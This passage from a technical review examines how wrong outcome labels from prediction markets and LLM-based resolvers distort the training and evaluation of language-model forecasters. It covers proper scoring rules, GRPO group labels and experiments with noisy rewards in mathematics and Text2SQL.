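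The other 99% of proposals are harder to assess, because a wrong answer can go unchallenged. An objector has to post a bond of about $750, so a trader with $50 at stake has little reason to object. On an obscure market, nobody may be watching during the two hours allowed for objections. If one in 200 undisputed proposals were wrong, Polymarket's records up to November 2025 would contain about 790 wrong answers that could not be found by counting disputes. None of these three studies of UMA checked a random sample of undisputed rulings against the events, so the real number could be much lower or higher.

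Nechepurenko reports that on the newest contracts, the first proposal matched the final answer in 99.8% to 99.9% of settled cases between September and November 2025, but warns against reading this as an accuracy rate. An undisputed proposal automatically becomes the final answer, so a match is guaranteed in nearly every case.

Anyone who turns these records into training data also has to be careful with rule texts and dates. Polymarket issued official clarifications on 1,350 of the questions in the census, usually before anyone had proposed an answer. Training on only the original rules would give the model a different text from the one the voters applied, but the final text might reveal what happened after the question opened. A market also resolves some time after its event, so *Whether Is Not When* dated each event by the first web report that satisfied the market's rules. A training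 program that used the resolution date instead could show the model articles that already reported the answer.

### News articles

Researchers can also start from an answer and write the question afterwards. For *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) had a language model write questions that news articles from the summer of 2024 answered, phrased as if the events were still to come. Because articles mostly report things that happened, most such questions resolve yes. To get more questions that resolve no, the team had the model change key details, for example by turning a question about India's wheat and rapeseed harvest into questions about harvests in Pakistan, Turkey and Iran.

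The original article does not contain answers to these altered questions, so the team took them from Perplexity, a service that combines a language model with web search. The team also used Perplexity to check the article's answers to the unaltered questions. It discarded a question if Perplexity could not determine an answer or gave one that conflicted with the article, which removed 2,095 of 4,762 questions. As with the lookup programs described earlier, the questions that remain after so many are discarded can overrepresent well-reported events.

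Paleka and colleagues estimated that Perplexity resolved over 95% of questions correctly. About half of the discrepancies came from contradictory information online that left even the researchers unsure of the answer. The error rate on questions with a clear answer would therefore be lower than 5%, perhaps half that. The appendix that reports the figure gives no sample size, so its precision is hard to judge. Because some labels might be wrong, the team scored forecasts with the Brier score instead of the log score.

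Badly written rules can also produce wrong labels, even with an accurate search tool. The Indian harvest question first defines success as yields at or above the five-year average, then as production at least 5% above it. A harvest 2% above average would pass the first test and fail the second. The question also resolves no if the data are insufficient, so a record harvest would be wrongly labeled no if its figures came out late.

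### Language models that search the web

Bosse and colleagues at the forecasting company FutureSearch made the most careful measurement of an automated resolver. In the autumn of 2025, their system wrote 14,073 questions about events due by the end of the year. Other language-model agents then judged whether each question was good, unambiguous and possible to resolve automatically. Filtering on these judgments and removing duplicates left 1,499 questions.

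In January 2026, three agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro searched the web and answered each question. Two had the same instructions and the third had different ones. When they did not all agree, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 acted as a tiebreaker. The system resolved 436 questions yes and 1,058 no, and annulled five.

An expert forecaster then carefully resolved a random sample of 100 questions by hand. The system had made four errors. It resolved one question as yes instead of no and another as no instead of yes, and it answered two that the forecaster thought it should have annulled. Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. The estimate is above 4% because they assumed beforehand that every error rate was equally likely, which has the same effect as adding one error and one correct answer to the sample, giving 5/102.

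The interval is wide, running from about 24 to about 147 wrong resolutions across all 1,499 questions. The sample contains only one false yes and one false no, so it also gives almost no evidence of whether the system errs more often toward yes or toward no. Such a bias can affect a trained forecaster more than the total number of errors.

Half of the errors were missed annulments. Similarly, half of the discrepancies in Paleka and colleagues' check involved unclear answers. The expert would have annulled three of the 100 questions. From this, Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4% of their questions need annulment, with an interval from 1.1% to 8.4%. Even at 1.1%, about 16 questions in the full set would need annulment, but the system annulled only five. The others that needed annulment received a yes or no that the evidence could not support. All five annulments came from the tiebreaker,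 because the Gemini agents tended to accept search snippets without checking whether the rules allowed the source.

Bosse and colleagues compare their 4% with the 8% at Metaculus and conclude that their questions are at least as good as human-written ones. The evidence for this is weak, because the interval around their 4% includes 8% and the two sets of questions differ in subject and time frame. In a separate review of 149 questions, expert forecasters rated 12 (8%) as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

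The error rate probably doesn't carry over to ordinary market questions either. The filter kept only about one in nine of the questions written, those that an agent had judged very certain to be resolvable by another agent, so a similar system would probably make more errors on unfiltered questions.

Agreement among the agents is only limited evidence that they are right. They disagreed on 131 questions (8.7%). The two agents with identical instructions disagreed with each other 70 times, while each disagreed with the third 100 to 102 times. Bosse and colleagues describe the disagreements as correlated and warn that voting cannot remove mistakes the agents share.

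Most of the failures they describe involve evidence that is hard to find. One question asked whether the US Treasury would add at least five people or organizations linked to Venezuela to its sanctions list by the end of the year. The Gemini agents got it wrong because answering it required searching a database. News outlets would report a US attack on Greenland, but they might not cover a minor bureaucratic act, so finding no reports did not show that there had been no additions. Another question asked whether the US Department of Transportation would list any road-safety grants on its website during a certain period. Gemini saw that the page had been updated within the period and gave an answer. Opus either recognized that the current page could not settle the question or, with different instructions, found archived copies from the right dates.

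Checking a question by hand took 13 minutes on average, even with help from AI. At that rate, all 1,499 questions would take about 325 hours, and a training set of 10,000 would take more than a year of full-time work. Researchers therefore usually check a sample.

### Agreement with other resolvers

Other researchers have tested language models against a platform's rulings, which takes less work than checking the events. Kota gave three models the same search results for 1,189 resolved Kalshi questions. Each model matched Kalshi's answer 81% to 82% of the time, and a vote weighted by their stated confidence matched it 83.4% of the time. The models are small or old by current standards, so newer ones might well do better.

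The three models' errors overlapped heavily, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.69. When all three gave the same answer, they matched Kalshi 88% of the time, compared with 58% when they split. But they agreed on so many questions that unanimous answers still account for 114 of the 203 errors made by a simple majority vote.

Kota's examples show how this happens. Three models were asked whether the actor Glen Powell would host *Saturday Night Live* that season. They were given ten articles about the season's hosts, none of which mentioned Powell, and all three wrongly answered no. For a question about whether the S&P 500 index would rise above a certain level, they were given only old forecasts and again wrongly answered no. In both cases the models treated missing evidence as evidence that the event had not happened. Two hand-picked examples cannot establish how common this error is, but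 a resolver that makes it would produce more false noes than false yeses on poorly reported events.

Wen and colleagues ran a similar test on 259 disputed Polymarket markets that had resolved. They told five models to use only information from before the UMA decision, asked each model three times and took its majority answer. The models matched UMA's final answer in 71% to 90% of cases. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with UMA most often, matching it on 232 markets and differing on 27.

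That result does not measure how accurate either the model or the voters were. The model may have been wrong in all 27 disagreements, or the voters may have been. On the other 232 questions, both may have made the same mistake, especially if the model read the same commentary as the voters. The 90% agreement implies only that the two error rates differ by no more than about ten percentage points. A model that perfectly imitated the voters would score 100% on this test even if the voters were sometimes wrong.

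### Where the errors gather

An average can also hide large differences between topics. The table shows how often the confidence-weighted vote in Kota's study matched Kalshi.

| Topic | Questions | Match with Kalshi |
|---|---|---|
| Financials | 30 | 93.3% |
| Sports | 269 | 92.9% |
| Entertainment | 230 | 87.8% |
| Politics | 311 | 79.4% |
| Cryptocurrency | 59 | 66.1% |
| Companies | 50 | 58.0% |

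If Kalshi's rulings are correct, a forecaster trained on these answers would get wrong labels on about 7% of sports questions and 40% of company questions. The company figure comes from only 50 questions and could be off by about 14 percentage points either way, but even the low end of that range is far above the sports error rate.

Kota also describes a Chainlink Labs test of a language model on 1,660 Polymarket outcomes. The model was right on 99.7% of sports questions but only 84% of political ones, and 89% overall. Every market had more than $100,000 in trades, so the events were probably well covered in the news. The researchers also did not exclude events that the model might have learned about in training. Both could have raised the scores.

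Disputes also appear concentrated in a few categories. In Wen and colleagues' data, sports accounted for 31.5% of disputed events, politics for 20.4% and cryptocurrency for 16.7%. These are shares of all disputed events, so they don't show how likely an event in each category is to be disputed. If sports made up half of Polymarket's events, for example, a sports event would be less likely than average to be disputed.

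Wen and colleagues also tested whether models could predict from a question's rules and dates whether traders would dispute it. On a test set of 549 disputed and 549 undisputed events, the best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Wen and colleagues conclude that the wording only weakly predicts disputes and that disputes arise mainly from later events, such as conflicting reports.

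Their own results suggest the signal may be somewhat stronger. OpenAI's GPT-4o was right on only 40% of the 1,098 events, which is too far below 50% to be chance. Reversing all of its answers would have given 60%, better than any model in the test. The rules or dates therefore contained some information about future disputes, which GPT-4o used the wrong way round. The models had also seen only twelve examples, so the test does not show how much a model could learn from thousands of recorded outcomes.

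## What a proper score teaches when labels are wrong

The automated resolvers that researchers have checked by hand get up to about one answer in twenty wrong. Under a strictly proper score computed from such answers, the forecast with the best expected score is *r*, the probability that the resolver records yes. This can differ from *p*, the probability that the event happens.

### From *p* to *r*

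A recorded yes is either correct, with probability *p*(1 − *e1*), or false, with probability (1 − *p*)*e0*, where *e1* is the false-no rate and *e0* the false-yes rate. Adding the two gives

*r* = *e0* + (1 − *e0* − *e1*)*p*.

The algebra that made *p* the best forecast under the Brier score works for any quantity that is either 0 or 1, including the record. The expected score of a forecast *f* against the record is

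(*f* − *r*)² + *r*(1 − *r*),

which is lowest at *f* = *r*. The log score and every other strictly proper score have the same optimum, because the definition covers whatever process generates the answers. Olmin and Lindsten (2021), in *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels*, state the result for classifiers in general: a strictly proper loss steers a flexible model toward the probabilities of the noisy labels. Someone who knows both error rates can work back from *r* to *p*, but the score alone will not do it.

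The factor 1 − *e0* − *e1* measures how strongly the record depends on the event. Liu and Chen (2018) prove in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* that the record and the event are statistically independent exactly when the error rates add up to one. In that case *r* equals *e0* on every question, so a model can learn nothing about the events from the labels. If the rates add up to more than one, *r* falls as *p* rises.

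### The penalty for reporting *p*

Suppose a resolver errs 5% of the time in each direction. Paleka and colleagues estimated an error rate just below that for their search-based resolver, though nobody has measured whether its errors are symmetric. The formula becomes *r* = 0.05 + 0.9*p*. The table shows how much a forecaster loses, on average, by reporting *p* when scored on the resolutions.

| True probability *p* | Best forecast *r* | Brier penalty | Log-score penalty |
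|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.051 | 0.0025 | 0.151 |
| 0.01 | 0.059 | 0.0024 | 0.057 |
| 0.10 | 0.140 | 0.0016 | 0.008 |
| 0.30 | 0.320 | 0.0004 | 0.001 |
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |

The values above 0.5 mirror these, so *p* = 0.99 becomes *r* = 0.941.

The Brier penalty is the squared gap between *p* and *r*. With these error rates the gap never exceeds 0.05, so the penalty never exceeds 0.0025. The log-score penalty is *r* ln(*r*/*p*) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *r*)/(1 − *p*)), which grows without limit as *p* approaches zero, because about one in twenty near-impossible events is labeled yes and each such label adds −ln *p* to the forecaster's loss.

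The two scores use different units, so their raw penalties can't be compared directly. Relative to the lowest achievable loss, reporting 0.01 instead of 0.059 raises the Brier loss by 4% and the log loss by 25%. The Brier score therefore limits how much a few wrong labels can distort an average. But it doesn't change the best forecast, and a model trained long enough on either score would end up reporting 0.059.

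Checking whether forecasts fall on the right side of 50% can easily miss this damage. Olmin and Lindsten prove that when label errors are equally likely in either direction, at a rate that may vary between inputs, the more probable answer stays the same but the probabilities become less certain on average and miscalibrated. In one demonstration, they trained a small neural network to separate two classes of points after flipping 20% of the training labels. It classified 98.4% of clean test points correctly, against 99.2% for a network trained on clean labels, but its probabilities were clearly less certain.

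Even that protection for accuracy disappears when one type of label error is more common than the other. With a 2% false-yes rate and a 12% false-no rate, the forecast is *r* = 0.02 + 0.86*p*. Events with a chance below about 14% get forecasts that are too high, and events above that get forecasts that are too low. An event with a 53% chance gets a forecast of 47.6%, which is on the wrong side of 50%.

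A model that reports *r* is perfectly calibrated against the records, so the usual calibration check shows no problem. Its calibration error against the events would be 0.025 with 5% symmetric errors and true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. That is larger than the 0.014 gap that Turtel and colleagues found between training on the log score and training on the Brier score.

### Rare events

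False yeses do the most harm on questions about unlikely events. For example, a resolver might have a 2% false-yes rate and a 5% false-no rate on 10,000 questions, each about an event with a 1% chance.

About 100 of the events happen, and the resolver records 95 of them correctly. Of the 9,900 that don't happen, it records 198 as yes. About two thirds of the 293 yeses in the data set are therefore false. The best-scoring forecast is 0.029, almost three times the true probability, even though 98% of the labels are correct.

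The false-no rate hardly matters here. It removes five of the 100 true yeses, while the smaller false-yes rate adds 198, because there are 99 non-events for every event. On questions about near-certain events, most errors are false noes instead. You therefore can't tell much from an overall error rate about how far off a model's forecasts of rare events will be.

The false yeses also account for most of the training pressure to raise forecasts. When a question is recorded as yes, the update reinforces the reasoning behind the higher forecasts in the group. On these questions, two thirds of those updates reinforce arguments for something that didn't happen.

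### Clamping

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives a toy proof that honest reporting can score worse than another strategy when some labels are wrong. In the proof, the questions' true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the resolver flips each answer with the same probability *e*, which is below one half. An honest forecaster reports each question's true probability *p* and has an expected log loss (the negative of the log score) of 1/2 + *e*.

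A more cautious forecaster reports the same probabilities but raises anything below a floor *t* to *t*, and lowers anything above 1 − *t* to 1 − *t*. This is called clamping, and its expected log loss is

1/2 + *e* − *t*(1 + 2*e*) − ln(1 − *t*).

Setting the derivative with respect to *t* to zero gives the best floor, *t* = 2*e*/(1 + 2*e*). This floor lowers the loss by 2*e* − ln(1 + 2*e*) compared with honest reporting, which is positive for every error rate in the allowed range and roughly 2*e*² when *e* is small. With 5% errors, the best floor is 0.091 and the loss falls from 0.550 to 0.545.

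The same floor follows from a simpler argument. Clamping gives many questions the same forecast, and the best single forecast for a pool of questions is the share that the resolver records as yes. For true probabilities between 0 and 0.091, *r* runs from 0.05 to 0.132 and averages 0.091. This argument applies to any strictly proper score, so the best floor for the Brier score is also 0.091, although the saving under that score is only 0.0003.

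Clamping only roughly approximates reporting *r*. When *p* = 0.01, the clamped forecast is 0.091, well above the optimal 0.059. When *p* = 0.30, clamping leaves the forecast at 0.30, slightly below the optimal 0.32. Reporting *r* on every question would reduce the log loss to 0.543, so the best clamp achieves about two thirds of the possible reduction.

The proof assumes that probabilities are spread evenly, which makes near-certain questions rare. This makes the proof more convincing, because clamping would have a larger advantage on a data set with more such questions. The proof also assumes a constant error rate, which is less realistic. Paleka and colleagues decline to propose a better scoring rule because that would require a model of the errors in each data set.

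Paleka and colleagues summarize the result in *Pitfalls* by saying that label noise makes scoring rules not strictly proper. More exactly, the log score is still strictly proper for predicting the resolution but is no longer proper for predicting the event.

Turtel and colleagues limited forecasts to between 0.001 and 0.999, a range much too wide to absorb ordinary label noise. In the toy model, a floor of 0.001 would be best if the resolver got one answer in 2,000 wrong.

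### One label for the whole group

In GRPO, the training program scores all the sampled answers to a question against the same recorded result. Higher forecasts score better if that result is yes and worse if it is no, so a wrong label reverses the ranking of the entire group.

The earlier group of four forecasts was 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.60, scored with the negative Brier score. If the event doesn't happen and the label is correct, the answer ending in 0.10 has an advantage of +0.115 and the one ending in 0.60 has −0.235. If the resolver mistakenly records yes, the advantages become −0.285 and +0.365. The update then reinforces the reasoning behind the worst forecast more strongly than a correct label would have weakened it.

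A wrong label puts all of a question's sampled forecasts in the wrong order, whether there are four or 64. If a separate resolver judged each of 64 answers and made independent errors 5% of the time, about three labels would be wrong and the other 61 would outweigh them. But all the answers in a group share one label, so at the same error rate about one group in twenty trains the model in the wrong direction, regardless of the group's size.

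Larger groups do help with a different problem, which is instability in the group's average reward. *MC-GRPO* (2026) shows that when a group has few answers, the average can shift enough that an answer's advantage changes sign depending on which other answers are in the group. The method subtracts the median reward instead of the mean, which makes the baseline more stable, but a wrong label still gives good answers negative advantages and bad answers positive ones.

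Wrong labels are less dangerous in mathematics, where a model rarely produces the particular wrong answer that was recorded. If the correct answer to a problem is 12, the recorded answer is 17, and no sampled answer is 17, every sample gets a reward of zero, so all the advantages are zero and the error has no effect. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) calls such labels inactive. *Pseudo-Labels as Rewards, Not Targets* (2026), which applies GRPO to speech recognition, makes the same argument about a mistaken word in a transcript. If no sampled transcript repeats the mistake, all of them lose the same amount of reward, and subtracting the group's average reward cancels the penalty.

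Yes-or-no forecasting lacks this protection. Any two different forecasts get different scores, so a wrong label affects training whenever the model's forecasts vary at all.

The effect of wrong labels also depends on the form of the reward. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) analyses rewards of 0 or 1 that flip at random, and finds that the errors multiply the learning signal by one minus the sum of the two error rates, the same factor that multiplies *p* in the formula for *r*. As long as that factor is positive, a correct answer still has a higher expected reward than an incorrect one, and training still improves on the starting model, although it settles at a lower rate of correct answers than with clean rewards. In forecasting, the errors flip the label before the program computes the score, which changes which forecast has the highest expected reward.

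### More samples and more questions

*Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) compares giving all the answers in a group the same random error with giving each answer its own. For GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, the expected update is the same in both cases. Sharing the error changes only how much the updates vary, which it can increase or decrease. In a toy problem with eight answers per group and a 10% chance that the grader marks a success as a failure, sharing the error more than doubled the variance. When Sakib trained a small tool-using model with the same error rate, the difference in learning was too small to detect.

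The errors in those experiments are milder than wrong labels in forecasting. If Sakib's grader marks every success in a group as a failure, all the rewards are zero and the model learns nothing from that group. A wrong forecasting label leaves the rewards unequal and reverses their order. But the result about the expected update carries over to forecasting. When a faulty resolver supplies the answers, Bereket and Leskovec's calculation for this form of GRPO holds with *r* in place of *p*.

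PPO and RLOO, two related algorithms that Bereket and Leskovec found to be well calibrated, would also lead to *r*, because they calculate the baseline differently from GRPO but use the same labels. Standard GRPO can do worse because it divides by the standard deviation, which can push forecasts to the nearer extreme. With the asymmetric errors described earlier, the event with a 53% chance has a labelled rate of 47.6%, so standard GRPO would push its forecast toward zero.

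A single outcome per question is a weak signal even when every label is correct. Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, tested this using school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75, treating each answer as a percentage chance. One copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the number itself, another trained on a single yes or no drawn with that probability, and a third received rewards only for formatting its answer correctly.

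The copy that trained on the numbers gave the correct number about 75% of the time, and the format-only copy did so about 67.5% of the time. The copies that trained on random outcomes averaged about 65% after 512 examples, with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points between runs. Levy concludes that the randomness usually did harm. But the gap from the format-only copy is one standard deviation, so it is safer to conclude that 512 random outcomes taught the model nothing useful. Levy also used the division by the standard deviation, and later wrote that this weakens the results from outcome-based training.

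Elsewhere in the thesis, sampling 32 answers per question instead of 16 made little difference. That fits the shared-label argument, because extra answers add no information about the event.

More questions reduce this kind of randomness and so give a more precise estimate of *r*, but they don't narrow the gap between *r* and *p*. Suppose a model sees 100 questions about events with a 1% chance, and 5% of the labels are wrong in each direction. The share recorded as yes will be 5.9% on average, with a standard error of 2.4 percentage points, so it might come out near 1% by chance. With 10,000 questions, the standard error falls to 0.24 points, and the share will almost certainly be close to 5.9%.

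Levy's alternative is to train on market prices instead of outcomes, using the 512 Polymarket questions with the most trading. Because a price is a probability, this removes most of the luck in a single outcome. But contracts pay according to the recorded answer, so a trader who expects the resolver to make a mistake has a reason to bet on the wrong answer. Prices are therefore also estimates of *r*, though they may be good estimates of *p* on questions where errors are rare.

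A forecasting model that trains on the same questions often enough could also move past *r* and memorize each recorded answer. Olmin and Lindsten found similar memorization in networks trained with a loss equivalent to the log score on images of handwritten digits, up to half of which were mislabeled. Within 500 passes through the data, the networks matched nearly all of the training labels, including the wrong ones, and their accuracy on clean test images declined as training went on. Using each question only once, as Turtel and colleagues did with their Polymarket data, avoids most of the risk of memorization.

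### When the error rate depends on the question

With fixed error rates that add up to less than one, *r* always rises with *p*. The forecasts are compressed, but a more likely event still gets a higher number. Under question-dependent noise the formula holds separately for each kind of question,

*r*(*x*) = *e0*(*x*) + (1 − *e0*(*x*) − *e1*(*x*))*p*(*x*),

and nothing keeps the order intact. The table uses invented error rates for four kinds of question.

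| Question | *p* | False-yes rate | False-no rate | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A team wins a televised match | 0.30 | 0% | 0% | 0.30 |
| A company makes a sale that it may disclose after the deadline | 0.30 | 0% | 60% | 0.12 |
| Two countries sign a permanent peace deal, and the resolver often accepts interim ones | 0.05 | 30% | 0% | 0.335 |
| The wording is so vague that the ruling is a coin toss | 0.05 | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |

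A model that learned these values would give the peace deal almost three times the probability of the corporate sale, although the sale is six times as likely. It would also give very different forecasts for the match and the sale, which are equally likely.

For the vaguely worded question, the two error rates add up to one, which is Liu and Chen's condition for a record that contains no information about the event. Every forecast on such questions moves to 0.5, whatever the true probability. Someone who sees only the forecasts therefore can't tell whether the model is uncertain about the event or has learned that the rulings are arbitrary.

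In a data set with both corporate sales and peace deals, the overall share of yeses may look right because the two kinds of error offset each other. A model can learn a separate *r* for different kinds of question only if it can tell them apart using the wording or the news. Otherwise, the best-scoring forecast is the average of *r* across them.

### Wrong answers in the test set

Researchers usually take test questions from the same kinds of source as training questions, so wrong answers also affect comparisons between finished models. Suppose two forecasters answer a large set of questions about events with a 1% chance, and the resolver mislabels 5% of the events that happen and 5% of those that don't. One forecaster reports the true probability and the other reports *r*. Lower numbers are better throughout the table.

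| Measure | Reports 0.01 | Reports 0.059 |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score against events | 0.0099 | 0.0123 |
| Brier score against resolutions | 0.0579 | 0.0555 |
| Log loss against events | 0.056 | 0.089 |
| Log loss against resolutions | 0.281 | 0.224 |

The forecaster with the worse forecasts of events wins on both scores as soon as the test uses resolutions.

Weather forecasters have studied this problem for years because the instruments they use to check forecasts make errors. Ferro (2017), in *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error*, shows that proper scores reward good forecasts of the observation, so a forecaster who is worse at predicting the weather itself can score better. Naveau and Bessac (2018), in *Forecast evaluation with imperfect observations and imperfect models*, work through the case of normally distributed errors. If the true temperature varies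 around its mean with a standard deviation of 2 degrees and the thermometer adds an error with a standard deviation of 1 degree, the forecast that scores best has a standard deviation of about 2.2 degrees. The textbook *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) gives the general rule that noise in the observations usually favors more spread-out forecasts. That rule can fail for yes-or-no questions. If a resolver misses 10% of true yeses and makes no other errors, the best-scoring forecast for an event with a 30% chance is 0.27, which is less uncertain than the true probability.

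Ferro also warns that changes in the quality of observations can conceal or imitate changes in forecasting skill. With symmetric errors at rate *e*, an honest forecaster's Brier score is worse by *e*(1 − 2*p*)² than if the forecasts were scored against what actually happened. The difference is almost *e* on near-certain questions and zero on toss-ups. If a platform cut its resolver's errors from 5% to 2%, an unchanged forecaster's Brier score on near-certain questions would improve by almost 0.03. For comparison, the ensemble that Turtel and colleagues trained on Polymarket and synthetic questions improved on the untrained model by 0.025. For the same reason, scores from question sets with different error rates are not safely comparable.

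*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) uses two reference data sets that disagree about the temperatures that occurred. It scores forecasts against each data set while treating the other as the truth, using scores that Ferro designed to adjust for observation error. The paper describes one data set as probably closer to the truth, but this check doesn't depend on choosing between them.

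Forecasting tests for language models rarely include a second record of this kind. *Pitfalls*, by Paleka and colleagues, recommends reporting at least the Brier score, the log score and calibration, because each has different weaknesses. That is sound advice for most purposes, but if all three are computed from the same faulty resolutions, a model that reports *r* gets the best expected Brier and log scores and perfect calibration.

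## What experiments with mislabelled rewards have found

Theory predicts which forecasts wrong labels push a model toward, but not how strongly a real model responds during training. Nearly all the evidence on the strength of that response comes from mathematics and programming. In the mathematics experiments, a program gives a reward of 1 if the model's final answer matches an answer key and 0 otherwise. In 2025, several of these experiments seemed to show that wrong answer keys did little harm.

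### The early case for robustness

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba, on a single problem with a slightly wrong answer key. The key gives 12.8, but the correct answer is the cube root of 2,048, about 12.70. The model's average accuracy on six sets of test problems rose from 17.6% to 35.0%, almost as high as after training on 1,209 problems.

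The team also corrupted the keys of the 1,209-problem set on purpose, by adding or subtracting small numbers and changing signs.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 17.6% |
| Reward for answer format only | 28.7% |
| 1,209 problems, 90% wrong keys | 31.2% |
| 1,209 problems, 60% wrong keys | 34.6% |
| One problem | 35.0% |
| 1,209 problems, original keys | 35.9% |

When 60% of the answer keys were wrong, the model's performance dropped only slightly. When 90% were wrong, leaving about 120 correct keys, the model performed worse than the one trained on a single problem.

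These results are less impressive when compared with the format row, where a model rewarded only for putting an answer in the expected box reached 28.7%. About 11 of the 18 points gained from the original keys therefore required no correct answers. Of the other 7.2 points, the 60% error rate removed 1.3 and the 90% rate removed 4.7. Wang and colleagues also report each run at the checkpoint with the best average on these same tests, so any decline late in training would not show.

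*Spurious Rewards* (Shao and colleagues, 2025) went further and gave rewards at random. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that random rewards raised the accuracy of the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. But models from other families improved little or got worse, and the gains largely vanished on problems from a 2025 competition.

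One explanation is that the Qwen model had already been exposed to the test problems. Given 60% of the text of each MATH-500 problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Other researchers point to a side effect of the cap on update size, or to the model's strength before training. The question remains open, and it matters beyond this paper because 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that train a model use one from the Qwen family.

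In another result from the survey, which is closer to forecasting, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, so that wrong answers earned 1 and right answers 0. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. With 50% reversed, it learned nothing, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%.

Reversing a question's rewards puts its whole group of answers in the wrong order, as a wrong forecasting label does. But the Qwen result measures only accuracy, so it is weak evidence that forecasting models can tolerate wrong labels. If 40% of "yes" outcomes and 40% of "no" outcomes are mislabelled, the best-scoring forecast for an event with a 1% chance is about 0.40. That forecast would pass an accuracy test because it is below 50%, but it would be nearly useless as a probability.

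### Wrong answers that turned out to be right

*Spurious Rewards* also reported that a model trained entirely on wrong answers came within 5% of one trained on correct answers. The wrong answers were ones Qwen2.5-Math-7B had produced that did not match the answer key. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) read 20 of them and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but only one in the key, and sometimes the checking program failed to recognize a correct answer written in a different form.

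To clean the data, Zhu and Kang had OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem. A checking program and then GPT-5 compared the supposedly wrong answers with that list. They inspected samples of 100 by hand, revised GPT-5's instructions when they found mistakes, and found none in the final sample. They removed 16.4% of the data and kept 12,769 problems with wrong answers.

The true share of correct answers may have been higher than 16.4%. At that share, a random sample of 20 would contain eight or more correct answers only about 1% of the time. Any correct answers left in the data would make wrong labels look less harmful than they are.

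Zhu and Kang then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on the cleaned set. When every label was wrong, the model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than when it was trained on correct labels, and 10.0 and 8.5 points lower on problems from two American school competitions, AIME and AMC. It did no better than a model rewarded only for format. Some of the competition problems appeared after the model's release, so memorized test questions cannot explain the whole difference.

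The average loss across the benchmarks grew with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. Zhu and Kang conclude that no level of noise is safe. But the loss at 10% is small and the experiment used only one base model, so the exact size of the loss at low rates is uncertain.

The training records suggest that the wrong labels did harm because they were the model's own typical mistakes, which it could repeat to earn rewards. Its average reward was 149% higher than with correct labels, and its answers became less varied. When allowed several attempts at each problem, its solve rate was up to 6.1 points lower than the untrained model's. Its accuracy peaked around step 200 of 600 and then fell, so reporting only the best checkpoint would hide the decline.

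Better algorithms did not help much. Zhu and Kang tested five variants of GRPO with half the labels wrong, and all five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO trained on correct labels. None beat ordinary GRPO on the same noisy data by more than two points on every benchmark. One variant, Dr. GRPO, leaves out the division by the standard deviation, as several forecasting projects do. That change helps calibration, but it did not meaningfully protect against wrong labels in these tests.

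Another variant, PGFC, corrects the learning signal using known error rates. It failed even though Zhu and Kang supplied the true rate. They attribute the failure to PGFC's assumption that errors occur at random across questions, whereas the wrong labels in their data depended on the question.

### Errors that people made

Zhu and Kang also studied errors that nobody had planted, using Text2SQL, the task of translating a plain-language question into a database query. They sampled 600 training examples from BIRD, a widely used collection. One author corrected the errors and another checked the corrections, which changed 372 examples (62%). They trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on each version of the examples, original and corrected, and tested them on a separately corrected set of questions.

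Models trained on the original examples were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones. PGFC did not consistently help, and models trained with it were still 5.1 to 16.3 points less accurate than those trained on corrected data.

Of the maths and code results, this is the most relevant to disputed resolutions, because many of the errors came from ambiguous wording rather than a random process. It also shows that the harm extends beyond small models and beyond one model family. But the error rate was about twelve times the roughly 5% researchers have estimated for automated resolvers, so the size of the loss does not carry over to forecasting.

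### Labels that a model can and cannot produce

The inactive labels described earlier are wrong answers that the model never gives. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* contrasts them with active labels, which are wrong answers that the model sometimes gives and that training therefore reinforces.

The researchers tested both kinds of label on a 4-billion-parameter base model, using 800 training problems. For inactive labels, they replaced the answer key with text the model was unlikely to write. For active labels, they replaced it during training with a wrong answer the model had just given. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, on which the model scored 24.8% before this training.

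| Share of wrong labels | Inactive | Active |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 37.0% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 35.0% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% |

Active labels did more harm than the other kind at every rate, but the difference was less than two points between 30% and 70%. At 90%, active labels left the model worse than it was before training.

Inactive labels also reduced accuracy, which fell by eight points as their share rose from 10% to 50%, at least partly because fewer problems had a usable key. The effect was more severe when Zhu and Kang used random whole numbers between 1 and 1,000 as the keys. The model should rarely have matched these, yet its accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model. Perhaps the few rewards went to lucky guesses, and training reinforced whatever reasoning had led to them.

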